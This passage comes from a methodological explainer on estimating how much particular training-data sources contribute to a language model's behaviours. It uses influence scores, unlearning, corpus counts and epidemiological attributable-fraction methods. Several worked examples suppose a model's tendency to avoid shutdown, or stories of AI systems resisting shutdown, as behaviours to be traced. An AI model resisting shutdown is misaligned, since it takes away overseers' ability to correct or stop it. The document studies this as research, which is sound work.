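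The result of unlearning also depends on the order of the original training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two linear models trained on the same two sets of data in opposite orders. They start unlearning with slightly different parameters, and gradient ascent on the same text makes their behaviour diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at least one of them must differ from the model that retraining would produce. The proof covers only simple linear models, but language models also train on their data in a particular order.

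In other cases, unlearning removes too little. In their position paper, Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that suppressed behaviour can return when a model trains on unrelated facts. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were slow to learn the missing biology even when trained on it directly.

Isonuma and Titov compared unlearning and influence scores with retraining. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn for the same number of steps. They measured how each removal changed the probability of toxic, biased and false text. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and real effects when all eight datasets were the same size.

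| Method | Toxic text | Biased text | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with an approximate Hessian | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Gradient products summed over saved copies of the model | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Unlearning each dataset | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Unlearning the test text and checking each dataset | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Unlearning did best on toxic text, where the real effects differed most between datasets, but its correlation of 0.42 means that the estimates explain less than a fifth of the variation in those effects. Isonuma and Titov also used the toxic text to choose their settings, which probably raised the correlation. Influence functions did worse when the datasets differed in size, with correlations of −0.34 for toxic text and −0.36 for false answers. These tests used small models and older approximations, so EK-FAC or TrackStar might do better.

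### Scoring kinds of text in Olmo 3

Matlin and colleagues combined influence scores with unlearning in a June 2026 study of social reasoning. They used TrackStar to score 5.7 million documents from Olmo 3's corpus, sampling up to 10,000 from each of WebOrganizer's 576 combinations of topic and format. They took the queries from four benchmarks, which test everyday social reasoning (SocialIQA), science reasoning (ARC-Challenge), and knowledge of social sciences and of science and mathematics (two parts of MMLU). They then averaged the scores within each combination and standardised them for each benchmark, so that 0 is the average across combinations and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

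SocialIQA's scores across the 576 combinations had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of each of the other three benchmarks, whose scores were much more alike. The most extreme combination was customer-support text about literature, which scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and −7.3 and −5.8 for the two MMLU benchmarks.

These scores can't be added up to give a share. TrackStar's scores have no units, and standardising sets the average combination's score to zero even if most text helps. The averages also don't account for how much text each combination contains. A combination that scores 16 but has 10,000 documents could matter less than one that scores 1 and has 10 million.

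The unlearning check only approximates retraining. For each of 24 topics, the researchers made the base model forget either the most influential documents or random documents on the same topic. If the scores are informative, forgetting the influential documents should do more damage. It clearly did on one of the four benchmarks, SocialIQA (p ≈ 0.00001). For MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. There was no significant difference for social-science knowledge, and on ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

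### Redundant text and disagreement between methods

A test from October 2026 suggests that influence scores are weakest when many documents contain the same information, as documents from one pretraining source usually do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a particular value. The model could have learned each fact only from the fine-tuning documents about it, so the researchers knew which documents should rank highest.

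EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time when each fact had one document, but when each fact had 50, it put only 45% of them in the top 50. TRAK's rate, from an earlier method that also compresses gradients, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which copied the form of the test question but described an irrelevant function. TRAK's success rate fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also declined. Simple word matching with BM25 did well throughout, because each invented function had a distinctive name.

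Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the 1 − p factor and to averaging over whole documents, since only a few tokens in each document contain the fact. They removed the factor by computing gradients of the log-odds instead, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, this raised the proportion of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

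The changes also helped in a removal test on a separate set of facts. When the researchers removed the largest number of top-ranked documents and retrained, accuracy fell 30% with EK-FAC's original ranking and 46% with the improved one. For TRAK, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40%, so the original ranking had missed most of the text that mattered. The best settings for pretraining remain unknown, because these experiments used fine-tuning and counting only the top tokens made little difference in the removal test.

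Different methods can also give very different rankings for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models fine-tuned on five datasets. Some methods used gradients, and others used the models' internal states, separate models that represent the meaning of text, or shared words. The rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based on text meaning.

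The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. For pairs that used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared shared words and the other compared the meaning of the text.

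Even some gradient methods had almost no average correlation with a version that included the Hessian, although their scores predicted that version's choices well. This could happen if the methods agreed on some queries and ranked documents in reverse order on others, because the prediction test allows for reversed rankings. If so, the choice of method could determine whether a source appears to raise or lower a behaviour. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose a method because it supports the claim they want to make. Their results don't show which method is right, and they too studied only fine-tuned models.

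### Choosing which source to ablate

A researcher can still use influence scores to decide where to spend a limited number of training runs. Suppose the candidate sources for a model's tendency to avoid shutdown are science fiction, news about AI, safety forums and survival stories, and there is only enough compute to test removing two of them. The scores can roughly rank the candidates. They can also point to sources nobody had suspected, as they did for Grosse and colleagues with the passage about the man in the desert.

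To estimate how much each source contributes, the researcher should multiply its average influence score by the number of documents in it, counting repeats, because a large source with a modest average can matter more than a small one with a high average. It also helps to rank the sources with at least one method that doesn't use gradients, such as word matching. A source that ranks high on both is a good candidate for a major contributor. If the rankings disagree, a short rerun of late training without each source in turn could help decide between them.

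One of the full ablations should test a source that people suspect but that has a low influence score. Otherwise, the experiment can't show what the scores missed. The prompts used to measure the behaviour should differ from those used to compute the scores, for the same reason that they should be independent of a filter's word list.

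## Estimating the share from corpus counts, and the problem of confounding

Corpus counts require only a search of the training text and a set of prompts for the finished model, with no gradients or new training run. The search is fairly quick. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted about 10,000 terms in two trillion tokens in roughly a day, using 900 processors. But nobody assigned the counts at random, so a correlation between counts and behaviour can come from anything else that differs between common and rare topics.

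Researchers can compare prompts or facts within one model, or they can compare released models whose corpora contain different amounts of the source.

### Co-occurrence counts within one model

Merullo and colleagues studied simple facts that link a subject (France) to an object (Paris) through a relation (capital city). For some relations, one linear transformation converts the model's internal representation of any subject into that of its object. They tested each transformation by using it to edit a subject's representation and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. Across two dozen relations, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training text.

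Fame could explain part of this, since pretraining data contains more text about France than about Tuvalu on every topic. The correlation was lower with the subject's count (0.66) and with the object's count (0.59). This suggests co-occurrence matters beyond fame, but comparing the three correlations doesn't remove the effect of fame, because all three counts tend to rise together.

Merullo and colleagues also found that the edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. This threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model of similar size, and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. If these thresholds were causal, a website that supplied 500 of a relation's 1,400 co-occurrences would matter a great deal to the larger OLMo model, but one that supplied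 500 of 10,000 would hardly matter. The researchers couldn't confirm this, because they changed no training data. They call the edits' success rate "causality", but the term refers to the effect of changes inside the finished model.

A high count isn't necessary for correct answers either. The OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average.

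### Adjusting the counts

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, made what they believe was the first attempt to estimate the causal effect of corpus statistics without retraining. They studied 32 models of an older kind that fill in a missing word, such as BERT, trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. One of their questions was whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in ___" with whichever place appears most often alongside Obama, ignoring the word "born". Their method has five steps:

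1. Draw a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the variables include the fact, the wording of the sentence, the corpus counts and the model's answer.
2. Use the graph to work out which confounders to hold constant.
3. Build a table with one row for each combination of subject, object, relation and wording.
4. Match each row whose object is the subject's most frequent partner with a row for the runner-up, keeping the subject and the wording the same.
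5. Compare the two kinds of row among pairs with similar counts, and average the differences.

The last step applies a formula called back-door adjustment:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Y is the model's answer, X is the exposure, Z stands for the confounders, and the sum runs over their possible values z. The "do" means that somebody sets the value of X rather than just observing it. For a yes-or-no exposure, the effect is the result for x = 1 minus the result for x = 0.

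In the corpus, the web browser Safari appears most often with Apple, in 269 sentences, followed by Google, in 256. Asked to complete "Safari is a product of ___", one model answered "Apple". It could have known the fact or only associated the two names, so Elazar and colleagues also wrote 194 sentence patterns that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that relied only on association would answer "Apple" again, but this one answered "Boeing".

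In the smaller BERT model, being the most frequent partner raised an object's chance of being given as the answer by 18.5 percentage points. Across 25 versions of that model with different seeds, the average was 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. The effect varied widely between relations, from about 58 points for capital cities to 2 for places of birth. It also depends on the training recipe. In RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same text, the effect was only 5.8 points, so an effect estimated for one model may not hold for another with an identical corpus.

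Elazar and colleagues interpret the 18.5 points as meaning that 18.5% of the model's predictions depend on the most frequent partner. In epidemiological terms, though, that figure is a risk difference, and calculating a share from it requires the underlying rates. The share would be 46% if the model gave the most frequent partner 40% of the time and the runner-up 21.5%, but 93% if the rates were 20% and 1.5%.

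The estimate also requires that the graph contain every variable that affects both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, and they leave to future work how badly a missing confounder could distort their results. Experiments like those of Nadkarni and colleagues, which edit the co-occurring documents and repeat part of training, don't need this assumption.

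Even a perfect estimate of this kind would be about a count over the whole corpus. To get one source's share, a researcher would have to count the co-occurrences from that source and hold constant those from the rest of the corpus.

### Following the same text before and after training

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used saved copies of partly trained models to measure how much better a model predicts a batch of text because it trained on that batch. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training.

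The obvious estimate is the model's score on the batch minus its score on held-out text, which it never trained on. This works only if the two sets of text are otherwise alike, and for Pythia they may not be. Practitioners sometimes remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out text, and duplicated passages are often easier to predict.

Lesci and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares changes instead of levels:

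effect = (trained text after − trained text before) − (held-out text after − held-out text before)

"Before" is the last copy of the model saved before it trained on the batch. The table shows an invented example. Each score is an average log-probability per token, and higher is better.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the batch | −2.50 | −2.30 | 0.20 |
| Held-out text | −2.40 | −2.35 | 0.05 |

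The model improved by 0.20 on the text it trained on and by 0.05 on the held-out text, which leaves an effect of 0.15. Comparing only the scores after training gives 0.05, which is too low because the held-out text was easier from the start.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's score on it would have changed by the same amount as its score on the held-out text. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. This holds almost automatically for one batch, but it would fail for a whole source if copies of the source's text appeared earlier in the run.

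Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorised text more strongly and for longer, and that memorisation also depended on the learning rate and the text's position in the training order. The results for small models predicted those for larger ones. These are average effects of batches on how well the model predicts the text itself. They don't measure how a batch about hostile machines affects answers to questions about shutdown.

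In principle, difference-in-differences could estimate a source's effect on a behaviour if the source entered training at a known point, such as the start of midtraining. The researcher would test prompts that the source covers and prompts that it doesn't, before and after that point. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the source, but trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't parallel on another. Suppose harmful responses rise from 10% to 20% on the uncovered prompts and from 20% to 40% on the covered ones. If both rates would have risen by ten percentage points anyway, the source accounts for ten of the final 40 points, or a quarter. If both would have doubled anyway, it accounts for none of them. Copies of the model saved before the source entered training can help to show which pattern the two groups were following.

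A cutoff in the data pipeline can also help reduce confounding. König and colleagues describe a study of tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers limit the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so some word pieces just make the list and others just miss it. The pieces near the limit are nearly alike, so which side they fall on is close to random. A quality filter with a fixed passing score could be used in the same way. If documents need a score of 0.50 to enter the corpus, a researcher could test the model on facts from documents that scored 0.49 and 0.51. The estimate would apply only to borderline documents, and it would be too low if facts from the rejected documents also appeared elsewhere in the corpus.

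### Comparing released models

The second observational design treats each released model as one subject. A researcher records how much of the source each corpus contains, measures each model's behaviour, and fits a line. Suppose each extra percentage point of forum text is associated with two more harmful choices per 100 among 20 open models. König and colleagues adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences, and each gives a different reason to doubt such a result.

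Statistical validity is about whether the estimate is reliable given the sample size. Twenty models is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller if several share a corpus or developer. The sample is hard to enlarge because few large models have complete public documentation.

Internal validity means that the association is causal, and König and colleagues consider a lack of it the main threat to comparisons of released models. Their leading example of a confounder is release date. Newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the models' designs.

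Release date could also confound a study of text about AI. People have written far more about AI since 2022, and over the same years developers have put more work into safety training. Newer models would then have more text about AI in their corpora and make fewer harmful choices, even if the text itself made such choices more likely.

External validity is whether the effect applies to the model in question. A line fitted across many model families gives an average effect, and the effect in one family may be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. Adding families makes the average more precise but no more relevant to a particular model.

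A measure has construct validity if it measures what the researcher intends it to. Developers often don't disclose their data mixtures, so some studies use how well a model predicts text from a domain as a proxy for how much of that text it was trained on. But a large model predicts forum posts better than a small one trained on the same forum, so this proxy partly measures model size. Merullo and colleagues instead trained a statistical model to estimate, from a language model's internal representations, how often a term occurs in its corpus. After they fitted it to OLMo, it estimated the counts of objects in GPT-J's corpus to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Some estimates were far off, including one for the constellation Boötes that was 346 times too high.

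Estimating a share also requires the rate at zero exposure, which can't be measured from released models because every large web corpus contains text about AI. This violates what König and colleagues call positivity, the requirement that every level of exposure in the comparison actually occur in the data. Without a model trained on no AI text, the researcher has to extend the line to zero, and the earlier dose curves show that the relationship can be far from linear.

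### What else differs between exposed and unexposed topics

Comparing prompts within one model removes release date, model size and training recipe as confounders. The remaining confounders are properties of the topics and the text.

Fame is the most important confounder for factual knowledge. A fan forum mostly covers famous musicians, and models also learn about them from newspapers and encyclopedias. Counts from the forum would therefore predict which musicians a model can answer questions about, even if removing the forum from the training data would not change the model's answers. To adjust for fame, a researcher can count how often each musician appears outside the forum.

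For unwanted behaviour, the confounder is often the hostility of the topic. People argue more angrily about immigration than about gardening, on forums and everywhere else. If a model responds harshly to prompts about immigration because of newspaper comments, political speeches or the wording of the prompts, a forum known for political arguments would still look responsible for all of the harshness.

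Text quality can also be a confounder. If a source consists of short, careless posts, the rest of the web may cover the same topics carelessly too, and the model's answers about them may be worse for that reason. Quality also confounds comparisons between models, because a developer who filters lightly keeps more of the forum but also more spam, abuse and machine-generated text from other sites.

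Duplication confounds these estimates because widely copied passages, such as slogans, jokes, legal notices and famous quotations, have unusual content. Many of them would be easy to predict even without the repetition. Counts made before deduplication also overstate the model's exposure to these passages.

### Selection on the outcome

A comparison can also go wrong because of how the models or prompts came to be in the sample. Suppose a developer trains equal numbers of four kinds of model, with these rates of harmful choices:

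| | Little safety training | Extensive safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 36% | 20% |
| With the source | 45% | 29% |

The source adds nine percentage points in both columns. On average, models with the source make harmful choices 37% of the time and models without it 28%, so the share due to the source is 9/37, or 24%. Suppose the developer releases only models with a rate below 40%, which excludes those with the source and little safety training. Among the released models, the averages are 29% with the source and 28% without it, so the share appears to be 3%.

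Safety training was unrelated to the source before the developer chose which models to release. The two are correlated among released models because a model trained on the source could qualify for release only with extensive safety training. König and colleagues describe a similar problem with benchmark scores, where some companies test many private versions of a model and publish the best result.

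Unlike confounding by fame or hostility, this problem exists even when the source and the other causes of the behaviour are unrelated in the full set of models. Recording how much safety training each model received would solve it in this example, because the nine-point difference reappears when we compare only models with extensive safety training. But outsiders rarely know how many models a developer discarded or why.

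The same thing can happen with prompts. Testers build red-teaming collections by trying to provoke bad responses, and they often keep only the prompts that worked. A prompt on a mild topic has to be unusually provocative to enter such a collection, while an ordinary prompt on a hostile topic may get in. Comparing exposed and unexposed prompts from the collection therefore also compares different kinds of prompt. Writing a fixed set of prompts before seeing any of the model's responses avoids this.

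### When the behaviour produces the text

A model can't affect the corpus it trained on, because the corpus came first, but its predecessors can. Suppose an early chatbot often claims to be conscious, and people post thousands of screenshots and transcripts. Those pages enter the next model's corpus, and the next model makes the same claim. The number of these pages is now correlated with the behaviour, but they might only record it without adding to it, because the developer may have reused the other training data that caused the first chatbot's claim.

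To help separate the two, a researcher can count only pages from before the first chatbot's release and check whether the model still shows more of the behaviour on topics with high counts. The researcher can also flag pages that quote a chatbot and treat them as a separate source.

Developers' filtering decisions can also reverse the expected correlation between a source and a behaviour. A company whose earlier model behaved badly may filter more of the source out of its next corpus, while a company without that problem leaves its corpus alone. If the first company's models still behave somewhat worse, the models trained on less of the source will show more of the behaviour. Epidemiologists see the same pattern when smokers quit because they are already ill, which can make recent quitters look less healthy than current smokers.

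### One set of prompts and four answers

An invented example shows how much confounding can change the estimated share. A researcher gives a model 2,000 prompts, half on topics that a forum covers, and sorts the prompts by whether their topic is hostile or mild.

| Topic | Covered by the forum | Prompts | Harmful responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Yes | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Hostile | No | 200 | 20 | 10% |
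| Mild | Yes | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Mild | No | 800 | 16 | 2% |

The subjects here are prompts, and half of them are exposed, so p in Levin's formula is 0.5 instead of 1. The calculation misses any effect that reaches every prompt, as it does when documents are randomised within one run.

Ignoring the topics, the model responds harmfully to 168 of the 1,000 covered prompts and 36 of the 1,000 uncovered ones. The rate ratio is 16.8/3.6, or 4.67, and Levin's formula gives

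0.5 × 3.67 / (1 + 0.5 × 3.67) = 65%

This is the crude share. It is too high because 80% of the covered prompts are on hostile topics, compared with 20% of the uncovered ones. Within each kind of topic, the forum only doubles the rate, so the adjusted rate ratio is 2. Putting that ratio into the same formula gives

0.5 × 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%

Counting the responses shows that this is wrong too. If the forum had no effect, the 160 harmful responses on covered hostile topics would fall to 80, and the 8 on covered mild topics would fall to 4. That removes 84 of the 204 harmful responses, so the correct share is 41%.

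Miettinen's formula, which gave the right share for high blood pressure, does so here too:

share = p₍c₎ × (RR − 1) / RR

Here p₍c₎ is the proportion of harmful responses that came from covered prompts (168/204, or 82%), and RR is the adjusted ratio of 2. Half of 82% is 41%.

Levin's formula goes wrong here for the same reason as in the blood pressure example. Even without the forum, 8.4% of the covered prompts would get harmful responses, compared with 6% of all 2,000 prompts. The forum therefore adds 84 harmful responses, not the 60 that the formula implies.

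The 82% can also be mistaken for the forum's share, which is smaller because the 82% includes the 84 responses on covered topics that would have occurred anyway. Someone who looked through a log of harmful responses and found that four out of five concern topics from the forum might report that figure as the forum's share.

### A common error in epidemiology

Combining an adjusted ratio with Levin's formula is an old mistake. Flegal (2014), in *Bias in calculation of attributable fractions using relative risks from non-smokers only*, quotes Rockhill, Newman and Weinberg, who in 1998 called it "probably the most common error" in calculating attributable fractions. Flegal found it in three prominent American estimates of deaths due to excess weight, published between 1999 and 2004.

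Because smoking is closely related to both weight and death, those studies took their rate ratios from people who had never smoked and applied them to the whole population. In Flegal's simplified example, being overweight multiplies the risk of death by 1.2 in both smokers and non-smokers. Levin's formula gives 9.1% as the share of deaths due to being overweight, but the true share is 7.4%. The error is in the opposite direction from the one in the forum example because smokers, who have the higher risk of death, are less likely to be overweight.

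A researcher studying a corpus could easily do the same thing by estimating the ratio on mild topics, where there is less confounding, and applying it to all prompts. The ratio of 2 would be correct, but the estimated share would still be 33%.

Miettinen's formula needs the proportion of harmful responses that came from covered prompts, which published results may not include. Ferguson and colleagues draw attention to a version that uses both the crude ratio, RR₍u₎, and the adjusted one, RR:

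share = [p × RR₍u₎ / (1 + p × (RR₍u₎ − 1))] × (RR − 1) / RR

With p = 0.5, a crude ratio of 4.67 and an adjusted ratio of 2, the part in square brackets is 82%, and the result is again 41%.

Both versions assume that the ratio is the same for every kind of topic. If the forum raised the rate on mild topics from 2% to 10% instead of 4%, the ratio would be 5 on mild topics and 2 on the others. The true share, found by counting responses, would be 44%. If we compare the rate when every prompt on both kinds of topic is exposed with the rate when none is, the overall ratio is 2.5, and Miettinen's formula gives a share of 50%, which is too high. In an example from Ferguson and colleagues, the same shortcut gives a share that is too low, at 34.6% instead of 38.5%. Miettinen's formula needs the ratio among the exposed, which is 2.14 here, but it is simpler to work out the excess for each kind of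 topic and add the results.

### Checking by stratification

In the example, sorting prompts into strata, which are groups with the same value of the confounder, removed the confounding. For factual recall, a researcher could group people by how often their names appear outside the source, then compare people the source covers with people it doesn't within each group.

The groups have to be narrow enough that the counts within each one are similar. Elazar and colleagues used five ranges of co-occurrence count, the highest of which included everything above 1,000. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, so both pairs fall into that range and the adjustment doesn't remove the tenfold difference between them. But a narrow group can lack either exposed or unexposed prompts. If an AI safety forum has discussed every scenario about shutdown, there are no uncovered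 shutdown prompts to compare with, and stratification can't estimate the forum's effect on shutdown prompts. König and colleagues note that adjusting for confounders makes positivity harder to satisfy, because every group must then contain both exposed and unexposed subjects.

A classifier that sorts 80% of topics correctly can still leave most of the confounding in place. Suppose it puts a fifth of the hostile topics in the mild group and a fifth of the mild topics in the hostile group. Adding up the excess within the two mixed groups then gives a share of 58%, which removes less than a third of the gap between the crude 65% and the correct 41%.

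A researcher should also avoid adjusting for anything that the source changes. The forum might make the model more sarcastic, which might make its responses more harmful. Comparing only equally sarcastic responses would then hide part of the forum's effect. Topic and fame are safer to adjust for because the model's training can't change them.

### Checking with negative controls

Stratification works only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and can measure. A negative control is a comparison in which the exposure can't have had an effect, so any association must come from something else. Epidemiologists have used negative controls to test the benefits of flu vaccine for older people. As *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* recounts, researchers found that vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital during the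 flu season, but the difference was almost as large before the season began. The vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

For a corpus, an older model can provide a negative control outcome, meaning an outcome that the exposure couldn't have affected. Suppose a developer trained a model before the forum existed. The researcher gives it the same 2,000 prompts, and it responds harmfully to 8.4% of those on topics that the forum would later cover and 3.6% of the others. The forum can't be responsible for this ratio of 2.33. Dividing the newer model's crude ratio of 4.67 by 2.33 gives 2, the correct adjusted ratio, without the researcher having to measure hostility. The correction assumes that, without the forum, the ratio would be the same in both models. That assumption would fail if the newer model had safety training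 aimed at hostile topics.

Posts written after the corpus cutoff can serve as a negative control exposure, which is an exposure that can't affect the outcome. The researcher takes topics that the forum's users hadn't discussed before the cutoff and splits them by whether users discussed them later. If the model behaves worse on the topics that users later discussed, then whatever attracts users to a topic also provokes harmful responses from the model.

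Elazar and colleagues used untrained models, with random parameters, as a control. Corpus counts can't influence a model that wasn't trained on the corpus, and the estimated effects of the most frequent partner were all within half a percentage point of zero. For the object that appears most often with a given sentence pattern, the estimates ranged from −3.5 to 3.6 points, so the smaller effects of that kind may be noise. This control can detect faults in the test, such as a list of possible answers that favours one object, but not confounding by fame, because an untrained model hasn't learned anything about famous people from other text.

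In general, a control is informative only if the same confounders affect both it and the main comparison. *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026) advises listing the likely confounders first, then looking for a control that they affect in the same way. *Negative controls* (2023) warns that even then, two biases can cancel so that the control shows no association, and that an association in the control may come from measurement error or selection instead of confounding. The older model in the example might have trained on a different forum about the same topics. If so, dividing by its ratio would remove too much.

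### Checking with the E-value

When no suitable control exists, a researcher can estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed the E-value to measure this in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It is the smallest rate ratio that the confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, after adjustment for the measured confounders, to account for the whole association.

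Suppose a confounder is up to a times as common among exposed prompts as among unexposed ones, and multiplies the rate of harmful responses by up to b. It can then inflate the observed ratio by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal and solving for the value that produces the observed ratio gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the adjusted ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To fully explain the forum's apparent effect, a hidden confounder would have to be 3.4 times as common among covered prompts as among uncovered ones and multiply the rate of harmful responses by 3.4. A confounder weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. For a ratio below 1, the researcher uses 1/RR in the formula.

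Whether an E-value of 3.4 is large depends on which confounders are plausible, and the measured ones are a useful guide. Hostile topics are four times as common among covered prompts as among uncovered ones (80% against 20%), and they produce harmful responses at five times the rate of other topics. Hostility could therefore inflate a ratio by a factor of up to 4 × 5 / (4 + 5 − 1), or 2.5. A second, unmeasured confounder of the same strength could produce the entire ratio of 2. This is much weaker evidence than that linking smoking to lung cancer, where a ratio of 13.7 has an E-value of about 27.

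The usual E-value tests whether there is any effect, but the question here is how large the share is. To find how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce the ratio from 2 to some smaller value, the researcher divides 2 by that value and puts the result into the E-value formula. A ratio of 1.25, for example, would mean that the forum accounts for a fifth of the harmful responses on covered topics instead of half. Since 2/1.25 is 1.6, a confounder with ratios of 2.6 could reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.25.

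The calculation should also account for chance. If the 2,000 prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the adjusted ratio runs from about 1.35 to 2.96. The E-value for the lower end is only 2.0, so chance and a moderate confounder together could explain the association.

Studies that report odds ratios need another adjustment. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (2025) recommends using the square root of the odds ratio in place of RR when the outcome occurs in 15% or more of cases. Many of the behaviours studied in this field occur at least that often in tests designed to provoke them.

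*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) acknowledges that researchers sometimes misuse E-values. It also cites a sample of 69 medical papers that didn't report E-values, 52 of which didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. A useful report of a share based on corpus counts would give the E-value alongside the strongest measured confounder, and name the unmeasured confounders that might be stronger.

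## Dividing the share among several sources

Each share calculated so far is for one source. If a developer suspects that a forum, a genre of fiction and some news sites all cause the same behaviour, adding their separate shares may not give their combined share. Even when every estimate is correct, the total can exceed 100%, or fall far short of how much the behaviour would decrease if all of them were removed.

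### Causes that need each other

Epidemiologists explain this with a model that Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976. As *Educational note* describes it, a disease occurs when several component causes together make up a sufficient cause, and one disease can have many different sufficient causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance, and who falls on an icy path years later and breaks a hip. The hip would not have broken if either the injury or the ice had been absent, so the fracture counts in full towards the share of each.

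They illustrate the effect on shares with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people a year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) would not have occurred without smoking, and 8 of 12 (67%) would not have occurred without alcohol. These shares add up to 142% because cases that needed both causes are counted twice. With neither cause, 11 of the 12 cases would not have occurred, so the joint share is 92%. Rothman and Greenland point out that such sums have no upper limit, since one case can have any number of component causes.

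In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The objection fails because asbestos and smoking can both contribute to the same cancer. Similarly, finding that AI safety forums account for 70% of a behaviour wouldn't limit science fiction to the other 30%.

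Shares can also add up to too little. In two invented cases, a model makes harmful choices 10% of the time if it trains on neither of two sources and 30% of the time if it trains on both. In the first, the model learns from one source that it is an AI system, and the other source contains stories in which AI systems resist being shut down. The stories have little effect unless the model has also learned that they are about systems like itself. In the second, the sources are two forums whose stories are much the same.

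| | Sources that need each other | Sources that duplicate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither source | 10% | 10% |
| Rate with either one alone | 12% | 28% |
| Rate with both | 30% | 30% |
| Share of each source, removed alone | 60% | 7% |
| Sum of the two shares | 120% | 13% |
| Share of both, removed together | 67% | 67% |

Removing one source prevents 18 of the 30 harmful choices per 100 in the first case, but only 2 in the second. A developer who tested the two forums one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Real corpora probably contain a lot of this duplication. Nadkarni and colleagues note that removing the documents relevant to a fact didn't always stop a model from learning it.

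Average rates don't always show which pattern is present. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. The proportion who fall ill is 0% with neither exposure, 50% with one and 100% with both, so the two effects appear to add up. The rates would be the same if each person were sensitive to a different exposure and the causes never interacted. A researcher who has trained all four models can give them the same prompts and compare individual answers, though some answers will also change by chance between training runs.

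### Removing the sources in order

In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed two further kinds of attributable fraction for diseases with several causes. The first, the sequential fraction, is the extra share that disappears when we remove one cause after already removing certain others. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, give it a causal definition, which for a source j and a set S of sources already removed is

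sequential share of j = (rate without S − rate without S and j) / rate with all sources

When the two sources depend on each other, the first one removed has a share of 60% and the second has 7%. When they are duplicates, the first has 7% and the second has 60%. In both cases, the shares add up to the joint share of 67%. With more sources, the shares still add up to the joint share, whatever order the sources are removed in.

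Sequential fractions are useful when the order of removal is known. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* recommends them for health measures that governments introduce one after another. A developer who has already decided to drop one forum should use a second forum's sequential fraction to decide whether to drop that one too.

Removing one cause can also change the amount of another. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of a better diet, which lowers blood pressure and so leaves less for a later blood pressure treatment to prevent, and they warn that the usual calculations ignore this. Replacement text can have a similar effect in a corpus. Suppose two forums each supply 10% of the tokens, and the developer removes one and fills the gap with more of everything else. The other forum then supplies 11.1%, which could make the first look less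 important than it is. Filling every gap with the same kind of unrelated text avoids this.

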